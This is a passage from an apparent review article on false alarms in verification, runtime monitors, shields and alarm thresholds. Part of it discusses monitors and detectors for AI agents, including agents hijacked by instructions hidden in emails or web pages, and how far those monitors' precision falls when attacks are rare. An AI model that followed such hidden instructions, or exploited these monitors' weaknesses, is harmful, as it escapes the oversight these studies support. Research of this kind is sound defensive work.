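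*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general procedure, *branch and bound*, as a remedy for false alarms. The verifier first tries to prove the property with a fast relaxation. If that fails, it runs the real network on the counterexample that the relaxation produced. If the counterexample is real, the property is false. If it is spurious, the verifier splits the problem in two and tries again. In larger networks it usually splits on a ReLU rather than on the input. One sub-problem assumes that the ReLU's input is positive and the other that it is negative. The ReLU is linear in each, so it no longer adds approximation error.

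Once the verifier has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, it has nothing left to approximate, so no false alarms remain. But each split can double the number of sub-problems. Thirty undecided ReLUs could produce more than a billion sub-problems, and image classifiers have thousands of ReLUs. The method works only because many sub-problems can be verified before every ReLU is fixed. If the verifier runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

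Plain branch and bound examines sub-problems in the order they arise. Fukuda and colleagues had the verifier favour those that still fail the relaxed check by a wide margin after many splits, since these are more likely to contain a real counterexample. With 1,000 seconds per problem, their version solved 106 of 115 problems on one CIFAR-10 network, compared with 27 for the plain version and 32 for α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. On two smaller MNIST networks, it solved slightly fewer than the plain version. The tests ran on an eight-core processor, which probably put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, because its designers built it for graphics processors.

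Ordering the sub-problems better mainly helps when the network is unsafe. To prove that a network is safe, the verifier has to clear every sub-problem, regardless of order. False alarms depend instead on which ReLU the verifier splits.

### Choosing splits with spurious counterexamples

Many verifiers choose to split a ReLU with a wide input range or a large average effect on the output. Li and colleagues argue that the spurious counterexample is a better guide because it shows where the approximation went wrong. In their example, one ReLU has inputs from −2 to 18 and another has inputs from −4 to 4. At the spurious counterexample, the first ReLU's input is 8 and its true output is 8, but the triangle approximation allows an output of 9, an error of 1. The second ReLU's input and true output are both 0, but the approximation allows an output of 2, an error of 2. Splitting the second ReLU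 therefore removes the larger error, even though its input range is narrower.

In the example network, the spurious counterexample at *x* = 0.5 has a value of *a* that is 0.25 too high and the correct value of *b*. By the same reasoning, *a* is the one to split, which is equivalent to splitting the input at 0.

Li and colleagues' rule multiplies each ReLU's error at the counterexample by that ReLU's influence on the final bound. It counts only errors at the top of the triangle, since the verifier can already reduce errors at the bottom by adjusting the slope. Li and colleagues built the rule into α,β-CROWN and compared it with an established rule, BaBSR, and with a slower one, FSB, which tries possible splits before choosing. The table gives the mean number of branches and mean time per problem.

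| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.80 s) | 8 (7.07 s) | 6 (10.27 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.18 s) | 52,884 (30.90 s) | 19,768 (19.61 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.66 s) | 48,757 (29.37 s) | 34,936 (26.11 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.53 s) | 996 (9.64 s) | 651 (8.40 s) |

The new rule cut the number of branches from 1,699 to 8, but this saved less than three seconds per problem, and the rule did worse than BaBSR on two of the four networks. On CIFAR-10 Wide, it was faster on a typical problem (a median of 3.04 seconds against 4.39) but slower on average because of a few very hard ones. FSB had the lowest mean time on three of the four networks.

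The counterexample also accounts for only part of the improvement. When Li and colleagues measured the errors at the centre of the input region instead, the mean number of branches on CIFAR-10 Deep rose only from 8 to 11. Nearly all of the improvement there came from other parts of the rule, such as ignoring errors at the bottom of the triangle. The counterexample mattered more on CIFAR-10 Wide, where using the centre raised the mean from 52,884 to 79,847.

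### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a real counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so when a tool can't determine the answer, returning "unknown" is much better than guessing.

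The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 safe and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It left 209 unresolved, about 6%, and nobody knows how many of those are safe. If all of them are, and an operator treats each one as an alarm, the false alarm rate among safe cases is 9.5%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 problems settled. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

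The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, show how much branching contributes. It tries an attack and then bound propagation, and gives up if neither works. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, 139 of the 186 properties are true. SuperSimple proved 54 of those 139, so its false alarm rate was 61%. Three tools that also use branching settled all 186 properties correctly, in less than two minutes per property. When researchers first verified these networks in 2017, some checks took days and others never finished.

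These rates do not apply to everyday use, because the organisers want hard problems. For the benchmark on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, the designers removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. The winner left 40 of the remaining 200 unresolved.

The tools are also less reliable than the theory behind them. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. Some benchmarks contain hidden counterexamples to catch verifiers that report an unsafe network as safe.

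### The distance to language models

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That figure overstates what verifiers can handle, because the benchmark has only 18 problems and some of them allow only one pixel to change. Other large networks in the competition have only a few inputs, which keeps the region that the verifier must check small.

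The competition's vision transformers are a better comparison, since language models are transformers too. The two networks in that benchmark have two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times larger. The networks' designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

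Another problem, besides size, is defining a small change to the input. For an image, this is easy to do with a box around its pixel values, but there is no equally natural box around a sentence. The competition's safeNLP benchmark comes closest to one. Its designers took questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, generated rewordings of each, and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contains all versions of a question. The verifier has to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the same answer everywhere in that box.

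A proof of this kind covers the small classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers. A new rewording may fall outside the box. The box also contains points that match no sentence, so the verifier can report a violation that no user could cause. For a chatbot's own answers, nobody even has a formal property to check, as the earlier example of harmful advice showed.

### Training networks that verifiers can pass

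Developers can also change the network to suit the verifier. *Certified training* computes the worst output that a relaxation allows and adjusts the network to improve it, while also training the network to give correct answers. Salman and colleagues noted in 2019 that an exact verifier was fast on networks trained this way and much slower on ordinary ones.

The example network shows why accuracy suffers. Interval propagation gives a bound of 1, so the network passes the limit of 0.6 if its output is multiplied by 0.6. But this also lowers the real peak from 0.5 to 0.3. If 0.5 was the right answer at that point, the network is now wrong there, and it is no safer, because the original network was already safe. With the triangle relaxation, multiplying by 0.8 is enough, and the peak falls only to 0.4. A more precise verifier therefore requires less distortion. Real certified training adjusts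 all the parameters and finds better compromises, but accuracy still conflicts with passing the verifier.

Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained with a recent method. *Standard accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved that no permitted change to the pixels alters the label. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the first network has to tolerate changes of up to 2. Its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 83.5%, compared with well over 90% for ordinary networks, and its certified accuracy is 66.0%. When the same type of network has to tolerate changes of up to 8, its standard accuracy falls to 57.2% and its certified accuracy to 35.5%.

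Verifiers do not always reach an answer, even on these networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 checks, or 5%. Kaulen built a competition benchmark of 60 problems from the six networks and deliberately included a high share of slow ones. The best tool solved 38 of the 60.

Because of the timeouts, it is hard to tell from certified accuracy which of two networks is more robust. A wider version of the first network has a higher standard accuracy, 85.4%, but a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, so it looks less robust. However, the verifier timed out on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. If every timeout were counted as safe, the wider network would be ahead, by 74.6% to 72.6%.

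## Monitors that check a model while it runs

A runtime monitor checks only the current input or action, not a whole region of inputs, so it can handle networks that are far too large to verify. But it has to decide immediately, often several times a second, and a false alarm interrupts a system that was working correctly.

### Ranges of neuron values

An activation monitor compares a network's neuron values on a new input with those recorded on its training data. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, built one for image classifiers using the same intervals that program analysers use. They run the trained network on its training images and record the neuron values in a layer near the output. For each class, they group similar records into clusters and store the lowest and highest value of every neuron in each cluster, which gives one box per cluster. When the network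 classifies a new image, the monitor raises an alarm if the neuron values lie outside every box for the predicted class.

In one small example, the two neurons in a layer range over [0, 0.04] and [0.27, 0.39] for one class, and these ranges form a box. An input that produces 0.041 and 0.30 raises an alarm, although it is barely outside the box. Training images never raise an alarm, because the boxes contain all the values they produce, but a new image of a familiar kind can if the training set had nothing quite like it.

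Widening the ranges can reduce false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on five of the ten handwritten digits and tested the monitor on all ten. Making every range 9% wider removed the false alarms, but wider ranges also made the monitor accept more of the unfamiliar digits.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) reports figures for both errors. Its monitor records only whether each of 40 neurons is on or off. It accepts a new pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most a chosen number of neurons. The table applies the paper's percentages to 10,000 images of digits, of which the network misclassifies 119.

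| Neurons that may differ | Alarms | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 (69%) | 684 (6.9%) |
| 1 | 201 | 44 (37%) | 157 (1.6%) |
| 2 | 60 | 19 (16%) | 41 (0.4%) |

Allowing two neurons to differ removed 94% of the false alarms but also 77% of the errors caught. The tradeoff was much better in a second test, on stop signs. With a tolerance of three neurons, false alarms fell from 29.6 to 2.1 per 100 images, while errors caught fell only from 3.3 to 2.5. Nobody can know the tradeoff in advance, so it has to be measured on each network.

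Cheng and colleagues call their monitor sound because every alarm marks a pattern outside the stored set. That set over-approximates the training data rather than the correct answers, so a pass proves nothing about the answer. Even at the tightest setting, the monitor missed 37 of the 119 errors.

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, tested this kind of monitor on a laboratory race track, where an alarm would make a car drive more cautiously or switch off some functions. Cheng judged a false alarm rate of 1% too high for autonomous driving, because at ten camera images a second it means one false alarm every ten seconds. Tiny changes in the light could cause false alarms, so Cheng used interval propagation, the simplest method for verifying networks, to compute a range covering every value each neuron could take when a training image changed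 slightly. The monitor stores these wider ranges and so provably raises no alarm on any input that close to a training image. The false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. Detection of ice, darkness and construction sites stayed roughly the same, though Cheng gives no detection rates and calls the evaluation preliminary. Some other monitors raised no false alarms, but they also raised very few correct ones.

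Later monitors replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) scores an input by how many ranges it falls outside, or by how far outside it falls. The threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the false alarm rate was 18 to 20% when the unfamiliar images were clearly different from the training data, such as photos of house numbers, and 34% when they were similar to it.

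In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) began by setting a target false alarm rate of 1%. Their monitor tracks eight quantities, such as the network's confidence in its answer. Each has a lower and an upper limit, so they split the 1% equally among 16 limits, each cutting off the most extreme 0.0625% of normal cases. The measured false alarm rate was 1.03%, but the monitor flagged only 13.6% of images of house numbers. It was much better at detecting corrupted weights in the network. It flagged between 66.5% and 100% of inputs when the corruption ruined the network's accuracy, and about 1% when the corruption did no harm. The two studies used different networks, so their figures are only loosely comparable, but neither monitor had both few false alarms and few misses on unfamiliar images.

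### Sound monitors for robots

A runtime monitor can also be sound if someone can state the property to check and a limit on the measurement error. Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, monitored a simulated robot arm that must stay out of a forbidden region. The arm's sensors are slightly inaccurate, so the monitor computes a set that contains every position consistent with the readings and raises an alarm if the set touches the region. The monitor cannot miss a violation as long as the errors stay within the assumed limits. A false alarm causes an unnecessary emergency stop or an abandoned task.

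The set is a *zonotope*, a symmetric shape that the monitor stores as a centre and a list of directions. Every new reading makes the list longer, so the monitor must regularly replace the shape with a simpler one that contains it. Each replacement adds positions the arm cannot be in. The false alarm rate was 29.68% with the best of four standard replacement methods and 62.11% with the worst. Krsmanović and colleagues had the monitor select a method at every step, which reduced the rate to between 1.76% and 5.08%. But the method it selected at least 84% of the time had a rate of 39.70% when used alone. They suspect that occasionally using other methods keeps the shape in a form that suits the main one.

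All four methods are sound, so a bad choice can add false alarms but cannot cause a miss. The researchers could therefore let a small neural network choose the method without proving anything about the network. The rates understate the number of needless stops because they are measured against the full, unsimplified set and so leave out alarms caused by sensor inaccuracy.

### Shields and fallback controllers

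Some monitors take over when they raise an alarm. A *shield* replaces an action that might lead to a violation with a safer one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) describes *model predictive shielding*, which combines a learned controller with a backup controller. The learned controller performs well but has no safety guarantee, and the backup may do no more than brake. Before each action, the shield predicts the state the learned controller's action would lead to. If the backup could still keep the system safe starting from that state, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

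A vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle 12 metres away, and its shield checks every half second whether to brake. Without braking, the vehicle will be 7 metres from the obstacle at the next check. If the shield is designed on the assumption that the brakes slow the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second, the calculated stopping distance is 10 metres, so the shield brakes now. If the brakes can actually slow the vehicle by 8 metres per second every second, it needs only 6.25 metres to stop and could have continued until the next check. The cautious assumption protects against wet roads and worn brakes but causes a false alarm on a dry road.

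Even a shield with a perfect model of the brakes would make some needless overrides. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of these methods, points out that they check safety along the path the backup controller would take, not the path the system would actually take. Suppose a delivery robot must never stop on a road. At the kerb, the shield checks whether the robot could move for half a second and then brake safely. The check fails because the robot would stop on the road, so the shield keeps it at the kerb, even if the road is empty and the robot would be across in four seconds. This happens because the check has the backup take over at a fixed time, here after half a second.

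*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) reports how often safety filters refuse safe actions. The filters judge each action from a learned summary of the scene, and the researchers used recorded hazards to set the threshold so that a filter accepts at most about 2% of hazardous actions. One filter then refused 26 to 34% of safe actions, depending on which hazards were used to set the threshold. With a summary intended for safety, it refused 14 to 18%. Many of the false alarms therefore occurred because the first summary did not let the filter tell safe actions from hazardous ones, and a better summary roughly halved them at the same level of caution.

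Overrides can also affect what a controller learns. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), the shield generalises from bad outcomes it has already observed and blocks similar actions during training. Controllers trained this way performed best on most of the benchmarks but worst on two, probably because the shield had also blocked useful exploration. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents trained with a shield earned more reward during training but, once the shield was removed, performed worse and broke the safety rule more often than agents trained without one.

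Better planning can make a shield interfere less without weakening its protection. The filter in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) estimates how much each correction will add to later ones. The original safety conditions still apply even if the estimate is wrong. Across 100 collision-avoidance tests, the filter changed the controller's actions about half as much as a conventional one. The theory does not guarantee an improvement in every case.

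### Setting a threshold from safe examples

Ray set thresholds for a gate on AI agents from known attacks, in order to limit misses. *Conformal prediction* can limit a detector's false alarms in a similar way, using *n* safe examples. The operator sorts their scores from lowest to highest and uses the score in position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and an α of 5%, *k* is 95, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score.

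The method again assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, so a new safe score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It is above the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, which happens 5% of the time. This guarantee holds regardless of how good the detector is, even if it is useless.

With too few examples, the formula gives no usable threshold. For 50 examples and an α of 1%, *k* is 51, one more than the number of scores, so the monitor can meet its guarantee only by never raising an alarm. Ray's gate had too few attacks to calibrate on, so it had to block everything instead.

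The 5% is also an average over all the sets of examples the operator might have collected. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that many individual thresholds exceeded the bound. For 99 examples and continuous scores, the theory predicts that about 44% of thresholds will have a true false alarm rate above 5%, and about 2.5% will have one above 10%. An operator with only one set can reduce this risk by collecting more examples or choosing a smaller α.

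A change in the environment can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose safe scores follow a normal distribution and dimmer light raises all of them by one standard deviation. A threshold that used to flag 5% of safe cases will now flag 26%. If the change lowers the scores instead, the monitor will raise fewer alarms and may miss more violations. Some changes have less effect. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, successful robot runs scored about the same on new tasks as on familiar ones, but the researchers could learn this only by testing the new tasks.

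To bound the miss rate, the operator needs the monitor's scores on actual violations. According to *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), a study of robot monitors, calibration cannot guarantee that a monitor detects failures without either failures to calibrate on or assumptions about what they look like. The calibration formula requires at least 99 violations to guarantee a miss rate of at most 1%. If one run in 10,000 contains a violation, collecting that many would take about a million runs. Engineers can stage violations in a simulator instead, but then they have to assume that real violations will resemble the staged ones.

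### Many checks in one run

A false alarm rate of 1% per check can mean false alarms in most runs. If a monitor checks each step of a safe 100-step run and false alarms are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of such runs have at least one. Keeping the rate for the whole run at 1% would require a rate of about 0.01% per check.

Real steps are rarely independent, since strange camera images usually come in succession. Researchers therefore calibrate on whole runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version that applies the conformal formula to the highest score from each successful run. At most a share α of new successful runs will then raise any alarm, however the steps depend on each other. But if scores always peak when the robot grasps an object, the threshold has to be above that peak for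 the entire run, and the monitor may miss a smaller rise at a moment when scores are normally low. *SAFE* (2025) uses a threshold that changes during the run and still limits the share of successful runs flagged.

Another option is to wait for several flags. Sateesan and Dushku raise an alarm when two of the last three inputs are flagged. If each flag has probability *p* and the flags are independent, the chance of an alarm in one group of three is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. At their rate of 1.03%, this is about 0.03%. They also calculate that requiring four flags out of six would cause one false alarm in 9.2 million inputs, or about one every 11 days at ten inputs a second. For the harmful corruption that is hardest to detect, the chance of an alarm within twelve inputs would fall from at least 99% to 93.6%. Both false-alarm calculations are too low if false flags come in clusters.

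A monitor can check an answer many times without false alarms piling up. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a filter that estimates, after each piece of text a language model writes, the probability that the finished answer will be safe. It intervenes if the estimate falls below a threshold *c*. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 answers would be safe, *c* is 20%, and the estimates are exactly right. Of the answers whose estimate ever falls below 20%, at most a fifth would have turned out safe. Only 100 answers are unsafe, so on average the filter would intervene on at most 25 safe ones, or 2.8% of the 900. This limit does not depend on how long the answers are. Real estimates are imperfect, so a practical filter still needs calibration.

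### Waiting for more evidence

Sequential tests extend the idea of waiting for several flags. One of the oldest, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of inputs normally and 13.6% after a sensor fails, and that the flags are independent. A flag is 13.6 times as likely after the failure, so each flag adds the natural logarithm of 13.6, or 2.61, to the total. Each input without a flag subtracts 0.14. The total never goes below zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a limit *h*.

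If nothing has changed, the average number of checks before a false alarm is at least *e*^*h*, where *h* is the limit. That is at least 1,000 checks for a limit of 6.9 and 100,000 for a limit of 11.5. After a failure, the total rises by about 0.24 per check, so the alarm comes after roughly 30 checks with the first limit and 50 with the second. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer therefore delays the alarm by only about 20 checks.

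Whether a delay of 50 checks is acceptable depends on what can happen in the meantime. At ten checks a second, a broken sensor would go undetected for five seconds. The method doesn't help against a violation that happens only once, such as a single manipulated image, because there is no later evidence to wait for. Small changes also take longer to detect. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a procedure detected a change 60 samples late, and trying to react faster would have raised a false alarm before the change happened.

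This form of CUSUM also requires the operator to know how often the monitor will flag inputs after a failure. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes a method that needs much weaker assumptions. At every step, the method starts a new running estimate of some quantity, such as the average score, with a margin of error that remains valid however long the estimate runs. If nothing has changed, all the estimates are of the same value, so their ranges should overlap. The monitor raises an alarm when no single value lies in all of them. If each range is wrong with probability at most α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α steps, even if the observations depend on each other.

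A monitor can have a long average time before a false alarm and still raise many false alarms early, as *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out. If a monitor raises a false alarm at the first step half the time and otherwise waits 200,000 steps, its average is about 100,000. An operator who cannot accept this can instead limit the probability of any false alarm during a mission, or ever. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tested monitors with this kind of limit in 148 settings where the system still behaved as its model allowed, and the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the limit in every setting. This stricter limit usually means a longer delay before the monitor detects a real change, according to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026).

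## Why most alarms are false when violations are rare

Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, nearly all of a monitor's alarms may be false. When violations are rare, 1% of the safe cases can far outnumber all the violations.

### The formula for precision

Suppose that a share π of *N* cases are violations. If a check has a detection rate of *d*, meaning that a share *d* of violations raise an alarm, it gives π*dN* real alarms. If its false alarm rate is *f*, the safe cases add (1 − π)*fN* false ones. Precision is the number of real alarms divided by the total:

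precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

This is a form of Bayes' rule. For the 100 programs in the first section, π is 4%, *d* is 100% and *f* is 12.5%, which gives a precision of 25%.

Dividing the real alarms by the false ones gives a simpler version:

real alarms / false alarms = π / (1 − π) × *d* / *f*

Precision reaches 50% when true and false alarms are equal in number, so a check with at least 50% precision must have an *f* no higher than about π*d*. If one case in 100,000 is a violation, such a check can raise false alarms on at most about one safe case in 100,000.

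Reducing false alarms raises precision much more than improving detection does, because the detection rate *d* cannot exceed 1. A check proven sound has a *d* of exactly 1, but its precision is still low if false alarms are much more common than violations.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Overlooking π is usually called the *base-rate fallacy*. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

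Axelsson applied this reasoning to systems that search computer logs for signs of an attack. Axelsson assumes a small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users, and a single security officer, who probably has other duties, to handle the alarms. The computers write 1,000,000 log entries, or audit records, a day. Two attacks a day affect ten records each, so 20 records in a million involve an attack, a base rate of 1 in 50,000. Axelsson treats every ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks. The table applies the formula to these assumptions.

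| False alarm rate per event | False alarms a day | Precision if every attack raises an alarm | Precision if 70% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |

Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 events. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would give the officer 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson expected people to lose faith in a detector if even half of its alarms were false. He based this on studies of industrial plants, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

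*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), a longer version of the argument, compares the requirement with published tests. Several detectors raised false alarms 10 to 1,000 times too often, so only one in ten to one in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. Three others came close to the requirement, but Axelsson considered it an open question whether they would do as well in ordinary use.

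Axelsson acknowledged that the number of attacks was a guess. With 20 attacks a day instead of two, a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would give the same precision.

### An example with ten million transcripts

The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs a monitor over 10 million transcripts of AI agents at work, and 100 of them contain a violation. The monitor catches 90% of the violations and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It raises 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is 0.9%. If each alarm takes ten minutes to examine, examining all of them takes about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks for one person. That is nearly 19 hours for each violation found. The next section gives measured times.

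Catching all 100 violations would raise precision only to 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.001% would leave 100 false alarms, raise precision to 47%, and reduce the work to 32 hours.

The almost 10 million transcripts that raise no alarm include 10 violations, about one-tenth the rate in the original set. Only a sound check could guarantee that no violations remain.

### Tests with too many violations

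Researchers usually test detectors on data with far more violations than real use would contain. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines 11 evaluations of detectors for misbehaving AI agents, such as those that follow instructions an attacker has hidden in an email or web page. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

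One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained caught 77% of attacks and raised false alarms on 19% of safe sessions. Half of the test cases were attacks, so these rates give a precision, the share of alarms that are real, of 80%. If only 2% of sessions were attacks, precision would be 7.6%, with 12 false alarms for every real one. If 0.1% were attacks, it would be 0.4%. The detector's AUROC, a common summary of accuracy, is 0.879 in all three cases. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen safe session, so it does not depend on how common attacks are.

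*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar drop for a detector that flags when agents fail at their tasks. Precision was 97 to 99% on test data in which 87% of runs failed. At a setting that catches 63% of failures and has a 10% false alarm rate, precision would be 25% if one run in 20 failed and 6% if one in 100 did. Some newer benchmarks, such as *PreAct-Bench* (2026), therefore report precision at a stated base rate.

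The false alarm rate can change too, because some safe cases look more suspicious than others. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector that flagged 12% of ordinary safe sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", which are safe sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all safe sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

Raising the threshold does not always solve the problem. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that a monitor may have only a limited set of possible scores. If 0.5% of harmless transcripts get the highest score, any threshold that produces alarms has a false alarm rate of at least 0.5%.

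### When a mostly false alarm is worth raising

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth raising if a miss would do enough damage. Suppose that a case has probability *p* of being a violation, that a false alarm costs C_F and a miss costs C_M, and that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of raising an alarm is (1 − *p*) × C_F, and the expected cost of letting the case pass is *p* × C_M. Raising the alarm is therefore cheaper if

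*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss costs as much as 10,000 false alarms, the threshold is about 0.01%.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version that includes the costs and benefits of correct decisions. In one example, a bank that refuses a card payment gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate. If the bank approves the payment, it loses the full amount if the payment was fraudulent and earns 2% of it if it was legitimate. The bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment if the chance is above 3.8%.

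In the transcript example, the company examines 10,000 false alarms to find 90 violations, or about 111 for each violation. At ten minutes per false alarm, this is worthwhile if finding a violation is worth more than about 18.5 hours of work. Finding one that causes serious harm is worth far more than that.

The average can be misleading, though, when choosing a threshold. Suppose a stricter setting would catch 80 violations with 1,000 false alarms. The looser setting catches ten more violations but adds 9,000 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if missing a violation is worse than 900 false alarms.

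Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, calculated the best settings for two detectors modelled on entries in a 1998 test, which had 43 attacks among 660,000 network sessions in a day. They assumed that a missed attack is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. At its best setting, the better detector catches 72% of attacks and flags 0.015% of harmless sessions. This gives about 31 real alarms and 99 false ones a day, so only 24% of alarms are real. A looser setting might have been better still, since the 12 missed attacks are as bad as 6,000 false alarms, but this was already the loosest setting in their data.

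If more than one session in 140 were an attack, treating every session as an attack would minimize expected loss with this detector, even though about 99% of sessions would be harmless near that threshold. If fewer than one in 15 million were attacks, ignoring the alarms would minimize expected loss.

For catastrophic violations, both *p* and C_M are hard to estimate. A classifier's score may not be a realistic probability, especially if its training data contained too many violations. Elkan's correction for this assumes that only the base rate has changed. If half of the training examples were violations and the classifier gives a case a 99% chance of being a violation, the corrected chance is only 0.1% when the real base rate is 1 in 100,000. Setting C_M to infinity would lower the threshold to zero, and every case would raise an alarm, so the operator has to choose a finite figure, even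 if it is very rough.

### When reviewers can examine only some of the alarms

The cost rule assumes that someone examines every alarm, but review teams have limited capacity. For example, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors at the AI company Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50.

Suppose the reviewers in the transcript example have time to examine only 500 alarms. If they choose 500 at random from the 10,090, they will find four or five violations. A stricter threshold might raise only 500 alarms, of which 60 are real. The reviewers could then examine every alarm and find all 60, although the monitor's detection rate would fall from 90% to 60%. Ranking the original alarms by score and examining the top 500 would give the same result.

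*Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues, 2021) studies inspectors who have to decide whether to check each payment as it arrives. If they can check a share *k* of all payments, the best fixed threshold is the score that a share *k* of payments exceed. A lower threshold uses up their capacity early, so they cannot check later payments that are more suspicious, and a higher one leaves some capacity unused. C_F and C_M do not appear in this rule, because the real loss from checking a harmless payment is now the chance to check another one.

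Hassanzadeh and colleagues also tried a threshold that depends on how much time and capacity remain. On a public dataset of more than a million online payments, it did almost as well as waiting until the end of the day and choosing the highest scores. *The fraud loss for selecting the model complexity in fraud detection* (Brant and Haff, 2021) likewise recommends checking as many of the cases most likely to be fraud as capacity allows. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* measure precision only among the alerts investigators have time to check in a day.

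When violations are rare, almost all alarms come from safe cases, so an operator can set the threshold to match the team's capacity without any examples of violations. For about 500 alarms from 10 million transcripts, the false alarm rate should be about 0.005%. The operator can find the threshold from the scores of safe transcripts, but needs many of them, because only one in 20,000 will exceed it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* also recommends choosing the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle.

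Ranking cases by the probability of a violation works best when all violations do similar harm and reviewers can prevent that harm equally well. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers should also consider the possible harm, the resources a review takes and whether it can change the outcome. When reviewers could examine 20% of the cases in the paper's benchmark, a ranking that included these factors caught about as many wrong answers as a ranking by risk alone but left less harm. This result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors reviewers can correct.

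### What counts as one case

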